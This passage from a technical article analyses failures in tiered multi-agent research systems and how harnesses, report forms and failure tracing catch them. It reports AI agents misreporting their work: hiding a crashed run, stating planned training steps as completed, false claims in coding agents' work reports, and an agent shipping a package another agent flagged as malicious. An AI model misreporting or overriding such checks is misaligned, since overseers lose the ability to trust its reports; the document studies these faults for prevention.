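Other errors followed failed page visits. When a website refused access, the single agent answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. These gaps of 19 and 21 points are much wider than the overall gaps of about 5 and 7. A single agent receives the error message and can try another site, while an orchestrator that doesn't receive it may send the next subagent to the same blocked page. The affected items differed between setups, so missing error messages may explain only part of the wider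 gaps.

Orchestrators also sometimes failed to accept correct reports. One subagent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but its orchestrator recalled the date as 2022 and rejected the answer. Orchestrators openly disputed at most 0.3% of correct answers. More often they delegated the same task again, which they did after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones.

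The researchers tried two fixes, and neither worked reliably. First, they told subagents to list every page they couldn't open, then repeated the test on recent growth rates. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, still less than half the single agent's 89%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73% to 64%. With only 30 questions, changes of this size could be noise. They also told agents not to repeat searches, which lowered Qwen's share of repeated searches from 19.4% to 17.7% but raised GPT-5's from 4.4% to 6.6%.

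These were small sets of web questions, and all four models are now old. The researchers note that sending the orchestrator every subagent's full record would defeat the purpose of separate contexts. They didn't test the middle option, where the subagent saves its record to a file and the orchestrator opens it when something looks wrong.

### A form for reports

For that option to work, the report needs enough detail to show when the file is worth opening. The repaired brief for the training experiment required one row per run, with the run's settings and log path. A full form also has entries for error messages, code versions and anything the subagent didn't try, and the harness can reject the form if an entry is missing.

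| Entry | What it should contain | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One row per run, with the settings, seed, code version and status | Six learning rates look the same as one |
| Failures | The error message, where the run stopped, and what the subagent did next | A successful retry hides a crash |
| Not tried | Planned runs that never started, and checks the subagent skipped | The planner takes silence for a pass |
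| Raw logs | The path of each run's log | Nobody can check the other entries |

The failures entry includes the error message because just mentioning a failure isn't enough. In the study by Xu and colleagues, more than half of the information gap came from facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding a mention to a report didn't improve readers' scores, but adding evidence raised them by 19 points compared with a mention alone. However, the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose this evidence.

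Reports need space for such detail. Adding a free-form summary raised readers' overall scores from 51% to 52%, while a structured summary about twice as long raised them to 60%. When Xu and colleagues rewrote whole reports at equal length, versions that targeted the kinds of information reports usually omit had no detectable advantage over ordinary rewrites. Builders therefore have more reason to leave room for the evidence than to worry about the exact headings.

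The code version guards against reporting results from an earlier version of the code, such as accuracies measured before a bug fix. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases that users had challenged, one agent said its fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.

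The harness can fill in the run status, code version and log path, which leaves the subagent to explain failures and omissions. The harness should also store the logs where the subagent can't edit them, because a checker needs them. Given the full record and guidance on common reporting errors, GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues had labeled, compared with 60% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Logs of every attempt can also reveal selective reporting, which is why *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) required the research systems it tested to keep a version-controlled log of each trial.

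Suppose the baseline run with seed 3 crashes in the training experiment because its loss becomes "not a number". The code writer restarts it at a lower learning rate, gets a working classifier and reports that all ten final runs are complete. The evaluator scores the other four baseline classifiers at 90.5%, 90.6%, 90.8% and 90.9%, a mean of 90.7%. The restarted one scores 88.7%, which lowers the baseline's mean to 90.3%.

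If easy-first training averages 91.1%, its lead is now 0.8 points instead of 0.4. The planner had decided in advance that a lead of more than 0.7 points would support the method, so the hidden restart turns an inconclusive result into a success. On the form, the same events take two rows:

| Run | Learning rate | Seed | Status | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 3 | 0.10 | 3 | Crashed at step 4,200, loss not a number | logs/base_3.txt |
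| Baseline 3, restarted | 0.05 | 3 | Finished | logs/base_3b.txt |

The planner can now see that the restart broke the brief's conditions. It shouldn't just drop seed 3, because a baseline's occasional failure to train is also a finding. It can ask for a repeat with the original settings, and if that run crashes too, the planner has to state in its conclusion that one of the five baseline runs failed. To keep the first row from being left out, the harness can compare the form with its own list of logs and reject a report that omits one.

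### Several writers in one workspace

A file address is useful only if the file still matches its description. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can fail when several agents work at once: direct conflicts and stale dependencies. In a direct conflict, two agents change the same file and one may overwrite the other's work. In a stale dependency, an agent writes one file based on another that has since changed. For example, one agent reads data.py and starts writing train.py while a second agent changes the order of the values that data.py returns.

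Their system, STORM, gives each file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts a change only if

v_seen(g) = v_now(g) for every file *g* that the agent has read

Otherwise it rejects the change and sends back the target file's current content with a list of the outdated dependencies, so the agent can try again.

Simpler methods are to tell agents to stay out of each other's files, or to give each one its own working copy and merge the copies later. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared these two on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of Python libraries with missing code. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model and added STORM:

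| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Geng and Neubig) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| Shared workspace, instructions only | 56.1% | 65.4% |
| Separate working copies | 59.1% | 63.8% |
| Shared workspace with STORM | Not tested | 82.5% |

Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Liu and colleagues report that agents often ignored them and silently overwrote each other's work. On a second benchmark, where the task is to write the code behind a research paper, Geng and Neubig found that a shared workspace with instructions scored 55.5%, below the single agent's 57.2%, while separate copies reached 63.3%. However, separate copies only postpone conflicts until the merge, and with a newer model they no longer beat a single agent on Commit0-Lite.

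STORM's large gain also calls for some caution, because with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro its average score on Commit0-Lite was 2 to 5 points below the single agent's. STORM's Sonnet runs cost about $290 in total, compared with about $66 for the single agent, and the study didn't equalize the budgets. Version checks in a file editor also miss any changes a running script makes without using the editor.

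The 2026 version of InfiAgent avoids the problem by running its agents one at a time, but this means it cannot review literature while it writes code. For the training experiment, using a single code writer loses little speed because the scripts depend on one another. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists this pattern as one option, with the other sessions only reviewing. It also warns that one session can check files while another is changing them, which is another reason to give the judge agent its own copy.

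### Stale files

Files can go stale with only one writer. If the code writer corrects order.py after training the classifiers, results/runs.csv keeps its address and description, but its numbers come from the old code. A safer message would add a third part:

M(i→j) = (addr, desc, hash)

The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's content does. For each result, the harness should also store the hashes of the scripts, settings and data that produced it. A script can then compare the stored hashes with those of the current files and mark the result as stale if any differ.

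*Token Coherence* (2026) describes a looser safeguard that limits how many steps an agent may work from an outdated copy. This may be enough for a shared document, but a single step can start 11 hours of training on an old data.py. The harness should check the versions when it launches a run and give the run its own copy of the scripts, so that later edits can't affect it.

Notes need the same care, especially if the harness rebuilds an agent's context from the workspace at every step. A note that a learning rate of 0.1 works best may no longer be true after the data split changes, but the agent will read it as current. Each note should name the run and code version it came from. The harness can move stale results and their notes to an archive folder, which a judge can still read but the next snapshot won't include.

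## Finding where a delegation chain broke

Sometimes a result is wrong even though every run finished and the judge agent approved the work. The agent that reports it is often not the one that caused the error. With complete logs, a builder can trace the error back to the call that introduced it.

### The tracing procedure

1. **Rebuild the tree of calls.** For each call, the log should give the calling agent, the subagent, the brief, the report and the files that the subagent read or changed. Mark any call that the plan required but no agent made.
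2. **Find the first report that disagrees with the files.** List the files behind the wrong claim. Then take the reports in the order in which agents sent them, and compare each one with the files as they stood at that moment.
3. **Ask what failed at that call.** The fault can be in the brief, the work, the check or the use of the report.
4. **Test the answer.** Correct the suspected fault, rerun everything that depends on it, and see whether the result changes.

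| Place of the fault | Question to ask | Typical sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Did it contain every condition that the result depends on? | The researcher's request has a condition that the brief lacks |
| Work | Did the subagent do what the brief asked? | The files contradict the brief |
| Check | Did a test or a judge agent look at the right evidence? | The judge never opened the file that shows the fault |
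| Use | Does the report support the calling agent's conclusion? | The report mentions a problem and the conclusion ignores it |

If every report matches its files, the fault is probably in a brief or in how a report was used. With the six learning rates, the fault was in the brief, which did not require equal tuning.

The search runs forward from the earliest report because a fault usually becomes visible late. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the step where a failure can first be observed, such as a wrong final answer, from the earlier step that decided it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define that earlier step with a thought experiment. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, leave everything before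 it unchanged, and let the later steps adjust. The error is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assign blame differently when a later agent was supposed to catch the error. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have noticed, they hold the verifier responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then. A builder can use both answers, since the first shows how to prevent the fault and the second shows which check to improve.

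### How often each kind of fault occurs

Chandran and colleagues sorted Amazon's failed experiments by what went wrong, but tracing a failure also requires knowing which agent let it happen. The closest evidence on that comes from office work, debates and general-purpose agents, so it is only a rough guide to research code.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the software its role allows, and every task involves at least two departments. The researchers tested twelve models on 300 tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of them, although its agents did their own parts correctly 79% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task.

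The failed runs contained three kinds of delegation failure:

| Kind | Example from EntCollabBench | Equivalent in the training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Not delegated | An agent finishes its own part but never calls the specialist who should send the email and the meeting invitation | The planner draws a conclusion without calling the judge |
| Delegated with too little information | A specialist has to update an article but doesn't receive the text. It asks for the text, and the calling agent stops | The code writer has to tune both methods but doesn't receive the list of learning rates |
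| Delegated in the wrong order | A tester has to edit a file on a code branch that doesn't exist yet, and nobody repeats the request once it does | The judge starts checking while the last baseline run is still training |

The benchmark's designers illustrate these failures with examples but don't count them, so their relative frequencies are unknown. An agent's place in the chain may also matter. The agent that maintains the company's help articles passed 64% of the time when it started the task, but only 46% when another agent started it (391 of 855 cases). The two groups contained different tasks, so delegation may not explain the whole gap.

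In workflows with three stages, 77.3% of runs were correct after the first stage, 61.4% after the second and 24.5% after the third. Only 40% of the runs that were correct after two stages completed the last one. Some of this loss was unrelated to delegation. In one run, GPT-5.4 used the wrong identifier for a calendar and got an error. It didn't retry, and its final summary didn't mention the missing meeting. Step 2 of the tracing procedure would find this fault, because the summary doesn't match the tool's record.

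The earlier reference point is MAST, a taxonomy from 2025. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives these shares, which appear to be MAST's own:

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
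|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent drifts away from its task (7.4%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | A check approves faulty output (9.1%), or is missing or incomplete (8.2%) |

*Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks between agents, notes that the percentages changed between versions of MAST, so the decimals deserve little weight. The last row is still useful to builders because it shows that checks gave the wrong verdict about as often as they were missing or incomplete. Adding a judge therefore solves at most part of the verification problem.

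The largest of the recent counts comes from debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analyzed the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. A language model gave each failed debate one or more labels, which agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 200 debates.

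Recovery failures, in which agents don't make use of a correction or better evidence, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. Pitre and colleagues also labeled 500 successful debates and compared the two groups, adjusting for the mix of questions:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
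| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, and 91% of the successful debates contained at least one error of some kind. Finding a mistake in a failed run therefore doesn't show that it caused the failure, so the procedure ends with a rerun. The gap in recovery failures may be somewhat exaggerated, because the model that labeled the successful debates wasn't told how they had ended, while the original labels for the failed ones came from summaries of what had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues also caution that their data doesn't fully cover software agents or agents that work through shared files.

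Faults in how agents use a report are harder to count. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files worked for different people or organizations. It found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source unless the system enforced the check. Agents also failed to act on problems they knew about. In one software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package and marked it "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. Some of these agents had conflicting interests, unlike a planner and its code writer, and the paper doesn't claim that its runs show how common each failure is.

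Any count that relies on a model to label failures is probably too low. *MASIF* (2026), a study of what it calls implicit failures, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 1,828 runs. Two people audited 45 of those runs and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so human audits miss failures too.

### How well models find the responsible agent and step

Tracing a failure by hand is slow. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts each needed about 31 minutes per run, and the runs averaged 33 steps. One shortcut is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent and step caused the failure.

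Zhang and colleagues tested this with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first and settled those by discussion. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when given the log one step at a time. No single method was best at finding both the agent and the step.

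Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same dataset. These are the results on its longer runs, which average 29 steps:

| Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 34.5% | 7.0% |
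| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The 2026 percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so the two Claude models differ by just one run in identifying the failed step. Still, a current model can usually name the agent responsible, but it picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

Part of the difficulty is in the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with complete records, and tested the same method with and without the missing parts:

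| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs, and each agent's settings and role | 66% | 30% |

A harness should therefore save the exact text each agent received at each step, including its brief and any history the harness compressed. The ability to rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy a little further, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

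Early faults are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialists, the method found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third. A poor plan may do no visible damage until much later. Across the three systems in TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures, while agents that browsed the web or edited code caused roughly half.

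Failure attribution is more useful over many runs than on one. In the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures, although they were frequently wrong about individual runs. A builder can have a model sort fifty failed runs by the agent at fault to decide which agent to improve first. For a single important result, the model's answer is better treated as a suggestion of which report to check against the files first.

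### A worked trace

The following trace is invented. In this version of the training experiment, the planner in tier two calls three subagents in tier one: the code writer, the judge and a paper writer. The final paper reports that easy-first training beats random order by one percentage point, but another researcher can't reproduce the gain.

| Line | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief from planner to code writer | Train every classifier for 12,000 steps |
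| 2 | Job scheduler | Time limit for each job: 30 minutes |
| 3 | logs/easy_1.txt | Step 12,000 of 12,000, model saved after 28 minutes, exit code 0 |
| 4 | logs/base_1.txt | **Step 7,500 of 12,000, time limit reached, model saved, exit code 0** |
| 5 | Report from code writer to planner | All ten final runs finished, 12,000 steps each |
| 6 | Verdict from judge to planner | Success: ten models and ten logs exist, and both configuration files specify 12,000 steps |
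| 7 | Evaluator | Easy-first 90.6%, random order 89.6% |
| 8 | Brief from planner to paper writer | Supported: the lead of 1.0 points is above the threshold of 0.7 |
| 9 | Paper | With equal training, easy-first order raises accuracy by 1.0 points |

The fault appears in line 4. Easy-first training reads its images from a sorted file, while random-order training fetches them from all over the disk, which is slower. All five baseline runs reached the time limit with less than two thirds of their training done. The training script then saved the model and ended with exit code 0, which means a normal finish.

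| Agent | What it saw | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Code writer | The brief, the configuration files and ten exit codes of 0 | The last line of each baseline log |
| Judge | The brief, the report, the file names and the configuration files | The contents of the logs, which it was able to open |
| Planner | The report, the verdict and the evaluator's scores | Any sign that the baseline had stopped early |
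| Paper writer | The plan and the planner's conclusion | Everything about the runs themselves |

The false sentence is in the paper, but the paper writer only repeated what it had received. The first report that disagrees with the files is line 5. The four questions then narrow down the fault:

- **Brief:** It required equal training. It didn't ask for the number of steps that each run completed, which would have exposed the problem.
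- **Work:** The code writer's script treated an interrupted run as a finished one, and its report gave the planned number of steps as the actual number.
- **Check:** The judge confirmed the settings, not what happened. The brief's own test, which compares the two methods when all images have equal difficulty, also passed because it used short runs that never reached the time limit.
- **Use:** The planner applied its threshold correctly to the numbers it had.

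The cause is the code writer's script under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but it is the judge under Chen and colleagues' definition if the judge's task included confirming the training length.

The builder tests this diagnosis by rerunning the baseline. At its slower speed, the baseline needs 48 minutes for 12,000 steps, so the builder raises the time limit to an hour. The six runs used to choose the baseline's learning rate had also stopped early, so the builder has to repeat them along with the five final runs. The 11 runs take almost nine hours. If the baseline now scores 90.4%, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points, which is inconclusive under the planner's rule.

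### When another checking agent is the wrong repair

A short script that compares the last step in each log with the planned number would reject all five baseline runs every time, with almost no compute. Adding a second judge wouldn't help if it also read the configuration files, because it would approve the same runs. *Maat* uses fixed programs more generally, to check each handoff for problems such as missing fields and names that don't match between agents.

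Another checking agent is also the wrong repair in these cases:

- **The brief omitted a condition.** A judge that works from the same brief has no reason to look for it.
- **The evidence is missing.** If the harness didn't save the logs, no number of judges can read them.
- **An agent already found the fault, and nobody acted on it.** A second warning can be ignored like the first. The harness should block the next step until the calling agent has dealt with the warning.
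- **The agents share a blind spot.** A second judge on the same model probably has it too.

Pitre and colleagues likewise found that, in debates between agents, going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and neither did adding a hierarchy. Letting the agents look up documents helped more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

A new judge is worth adding when the fault can be found only by understanding the code, no existing agent has that task, and the judge can open the files it needs. One example is a script that ranks images by file size instead of difficulty. For most other symptoms, a change to a brief, a report or the harness is cheaper and more reliable:

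| Symptom | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every report matches its files, but the comparison is unfair | Tier two: the planner's brief | Add the missing condition, and require the report to show that the work met it |
| A report disagrees with the logs | Tier one: the code writer | Have the harness fill in the status and completed steps from the logs |
| A required call is missing from the tree | Tier two: the planner didn't delegate | Have the harness make the call |
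| A subagent asks for a file, or makes up a substitute | Tier two: the brief had too little information | Put the file's path in the brief, and have the harness reject briefs without one |
| A subagent fails because its input doesn't exist yet | Tier two: the planner delegated in the wrong order | Have the harness hold the call until the input exists |
| The judge approved work without opening the evidence | Tier one: the judge | List the files it has to open, or replace it with a script |
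| A report mentions a fault, but the conclusion ignores it | Tier two: the planner's use of the report | Block the next step until the planner has resolved the fault |
| The planner keeps sending subagents into the same error | Tier one: the reports leave out failures | Require the error message in every report |

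## Reading the published results of tiered research systems

Published scores measure whole systems, so a tiered system's high score can come from a strong model, a large budget or better tools as easily as from the tiers. To show that the tiers raised the score, a study has to change only the tiers.

### InfiAgent against the bare model

Yu and colleagues tested InfiAgent on five benchmarks and used GPT-4o-mini for every method. DROP asks questions about passages of text, HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python functions, GSM8K has school math problems, and MATH has competition problems. These are five of the eight methods they compared:

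| Method | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 73.68 |
| Model told to reason step by step | 78.5 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 92.4 | 48.8 | 76.02 |
| Several sampled answers and a vote | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 77.42 |
| ADAS, which designs agent systems automatically | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.72 |
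| InfiAgent | 82.4 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 35.6 | 74.44 |

The paper's abstract emphasizes that InfiAgent did 9.9% better than ADAS. This is a relative figure (74.44 / 67.72), and the absolute gap is 6.7 points. ADAS is a weak baseline because it scored six points below the bare model. More than half of the gap comes from MBPP, where ADAS did especially badly. InfiAgent's average is less than one point above the bare model's and three points below the average for voting, which needs no tiers.

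InfiAgent differs little from the bare model overall because its 13.0-point loss on MATH nearly cancels its 14.1-point gain on DROP. Telling the model to reason step by step was enough to raise its DROP score by 10.2 points. On the two coding benchmarks, which are the closest to research code, InfiAgent gained 2.3 points on one and did not improve on the other.

Yu and colleagues attribute InfiAgent's lower score on MATH to the overhead of calling tools, which they think uses capacity that the model could have spent on the math. They conclude that a single agent is more efficient for problems that need focused deduction instead of division into steps. The overhead explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and InfiAgent's score didn't drop on GSM8K, which is also math. They could test it by giving a single agent the same tool descriptions without any subagents and checking whether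 its MATH score falls.

The evaluation doesn't report costs, repeat runs, or test the system with a tier removed. The problems are also short, and none requires a shared workspace or hours of training, so even a clear win would be weak evidence about research code.

### Scores for finished papers

InfiHelper, the research assistant built on InfiAgent, has a separate evaluation. Yu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet review its papers and those of three other research systems on a scale from 1 to 10:

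| System | Scores of the listed papers | Stated average | Recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiHelper | 5, 5, 7 | 6.0 | 5.67 |
| AI-Researcher | 6, 5, 5, 3 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| Zochi | 6 | None | 6 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

Both averages that cover several papers are wrong. With the corrected figure, InfiHelper falls below Zochi's only paper instead of tying with it. The samples are also so small that one paper can change the order. Without InfiHelper's best paper and AI-Researcher's worst, AI-Researcher would lead 5.33 to 5.0.

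Yu and colleagues selected papers they considered representative but don't explain how they chose them. The papers cover different topics, and the comparison doesn't control for differences in models or budgets. People also refined InfiHelper's structure after InfiAgent generated it, so even a real advantage might not come from the framework.

A system's typical paper can be much worse than the ones on display, so it matters how those were selected. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six research systems the same eight topics. An automated review accepted 10 of the 37 papers it considered. Only one of those 10 was by AI-Researcher, and all the human experts who then reviewed that paper recommended a strong reject.

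The same study gives a reason to distrust a single model reviewer. Across the ten accepted papers, overall ratings from the automated and human reviewers correlated only weakly (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), although ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. The experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The rate was lowest, at 33%, for CycleResearcher, which writes papers without running experiments. Any new experimental result in its papers must be invented, so the true rate may be higher.

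The evaluation in *Claw AI Lab*, from May 2026, also depends on model reviewers. It compares the system with AutoResearchClaw, another research system, on three research topics and one reproduction of a published method. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored one paper per system and topic out of 100:

| Topic | Gain according to ChatGPT | Gain according to Gemini | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
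| Hallucination in generated video | +15 | +18 | +16.5 |
| Fake news classification | +22 | +9 | +15.5 |
| Student performance | +11 | +22 | +16.5 |
| Reproduction | +7 | +3 | +5.0 |

Claw AI Lab's average gains on the research topics look very consistent, but the two reviewers disagreed about where the gains were largest. Both it and the comparison system used GPT-5.4 as their main model, which removes one important difference, but their coding tools and workflows still differed. The evaluation included no cost figures, repeated runs or tests with parts of the system removed. The results may show that Claw AI Lab writes better papers, but they can't show whether its layers of agents are the reason. The abstract mentions five case studies, while the results cover four.

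### Comparisons with a simpler system

An early comparison with something simpler than a tiered system dates from April 2025. Gandhi, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchCodeAgent*, describe a planner that calls workers to read, edit and check code. They gave it descriptions of three machine learning methods, with starter code for each, and tested one of the methods on two kinds of model. They compared the system with a single model call and with a version of the system that had to follow a prescribed plan:

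| Setup | Code that ran without errors | High-quality code | Stated time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 18.8% | 37.5% | 62.2% |
| Prescribed plan | 31.3% | 0% | 31.9% |
| ResearchCodeAgent | 46.9% | 46.9% | 57.9% |

ResearchCodeAgent produced working code more often, but the single call apparently saved more time. Nobody timed any work, however. Gandhi and colleagues calculated the saving from lines of code:

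time saving = (1 − lines repaired / lines edited) × 100%

They calculated this percentage for each task and averaged the results. On the easiest task, the single call edited 17.5 lines on average and only 0.75 needed repair. That saving of over 95% raises the single call's overall average. If every line counts equally, ResearchCodeAgent saves 63% and the single call 48%, so the ranking depends on how the average is taken.

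The results by task are more useful. On the most complex method, ResearchCodeAgent wrote high-quality code in 37.5% of runs, while the single call never did. On the two simpler methods, the single call did better. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' explanation for MATH, that some problems don't benefit enough from several agents to justify the overhead.

But the comparison changed several things at once. ResearchCodeAgent could run its code, read the errors and try again, while the single call had one attempt. It mostly used Gemini 1.5 Flash but could use Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 when planning became difficult. The comparison lacked a baseline of one agent in a loop with the same tools, models and budget. The test with a prescribed plan comes closer to a controlled test because it kept the system and changed how it planned. Its result suggests that being able to revise the plan helped,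 but it doesn't show whether having a separate planner helped.

DeepCode, from December 2025, has a stronger comparison. Li and colleagues tested it on PaperBench Code-Dev, which asks agents to write the code behind 20 machine learning papers. DeepCode scored 73.5 out of 100, while the best single agent in the comparison scored 43.3. However, that agent used OpenAI's o1, while DeepCode used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. On three papers, DeepCode scored between 72 and 82 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but between 48 and 57 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of model could therefore explain much of the 30-point lead.

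On five papers, DeepCode scored 85.4, compared with 58.7 for Claude Code and 58.4 for Cursor, two commercial coding agents running on the same model. The 85.4 comes from the first of three runs on each paper, and the average over all three runs is about 82. Judging by the variation between runs, a five-paper average of single runs has a standard error of about 3 points. Using the three-run average, DeepCode leads by roughly 23 points, which is much too large to be noise unless the other agents' scores vary far more.

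This lead can't be due to the model, but it might be due to the budget or the tools. DeepCode cost about 9 per paper, apparently in dollars, and the study gives no cost for the other agents. A model graded the code by reading it, without running it, so the scores don't show whether the code reproduces the papers' results. The same limit applies to the finding that DeepCode outperformed human experts. DeepCode averaged 75.9 on three papers, against 72.4 for the best of three human attempts, and the reported uncertainty of 4.5 points is larger than the gap.

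### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues also tested DeepCode with parts removed. The largest effect came from removing its code memory, which stores a summary of each finished file. They replaced it with a simple rule that drops the oldest messages when the context window fills up, and scores on three of five papers fell from 70–92 to 33–43. Claude Code, a commercial agent using the same model, had scored 63 and 82 on two of those three papers, so DeepCode did much worse than it there without the memory, even with its planning agents still in place.

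The final verification step added only about 4 to 6%, and retrieving code from other repositories made almost no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues didn't test the system without its planning agents, so it is unknown how much those agents contributed. The best-supported explanation for DeepCode's lead is that it keeps good notes about finished code, which a single agent could also do.

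The Agentic Scientist, from October 2026, reports the largest evaluation of these systems. Lange and colleagues ran 70 research campaigns, covering five tasks and 14 combinations of a coding agent and a model. Newer models tended to produce papers that an AI reviewer scored higher, while the choice of coding agent had no consistent effect. But all 70 campaigns ran inside The Agentic Scientist, and none used a coding agent by itself, so the evaluation can't measure what the system adds to the coding agents and models.

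Two smaller tests did change the system's structure. Both used one task, improving a program that trains a language model to solve math problems, with three runs per setup. In the first test, two parallel workers matched the best score of one worker in less than half the time, but four workers brought no further improvement. In the second, two workers that couldn't see each other's findings progressed more slowly, but their final scores weren't significantly different.

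These tests suggest that parallel work and shared findings save time, but not that they improve results. Neither test changed the hierarchy inside each worker, where one agent proposes an idea and another tests it. Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable research depends on the orchestration as well as the model, which is a broader claim than these two tests can support.

The system also contributed to a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted, but Lange and colleagues say that people wrote it with the system as a tool. They checked the results and corrected the text before submission. For example, they replaced the draft's claim that a method significantly outperformed the standard one with a statement that the two were on par.

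| System | Same model? | Same budget? | Same tools? | Was a tier removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent, benchmarks | Yes | Not reported | No | No |
| InfiHelper, papers | Not controlled | Not reported | No | No |
| ResearchCodeAgent | Not fully, because it could call stronger models | No | Only in the prescribed-plan test | No |
| DeepCode, five papers | Yes, for Claude Code and Cursor | Not reported | No | No, only memory, retrieval and verification |
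| Claw AI Lab | Main model only | Not reported | No | No |
| The Agentic Scientist, structure tests | Yes | Same number of research cycles | Yes | No, only parallel workers and shared findings |

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of the hierarchy. Amazon's stepwise gains have a similar limitation, since each new agent built on earlier work. The controlled comparisons on software tasks came closer because they used the same model with and without subagents.

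### What a convincing test reports

A fair comparison needs a definition of equal budgets. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) says a group of agents should compete with the best single agent on the same total budget, which includes both the text that models read and the text they write. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts only what the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. In its pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalize a group for reading the same prompts several times.

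Whether a comparison gives systems the same number of written tokens or the same total can decide its result. Suppose a single agent writes 10,000 tokens and reads 570,000, while a group reads twice as much for every token it writes. With the same 580,000 tokens in total, the group could write only about 5,000. Counting only written tokens is reasonable for studying whether agents reason better together. A builder also pays for the repeated reading, so the total bill, including GPU time, is the better measure for choosing a system.

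A convincing test of a tiered research system reports four things:

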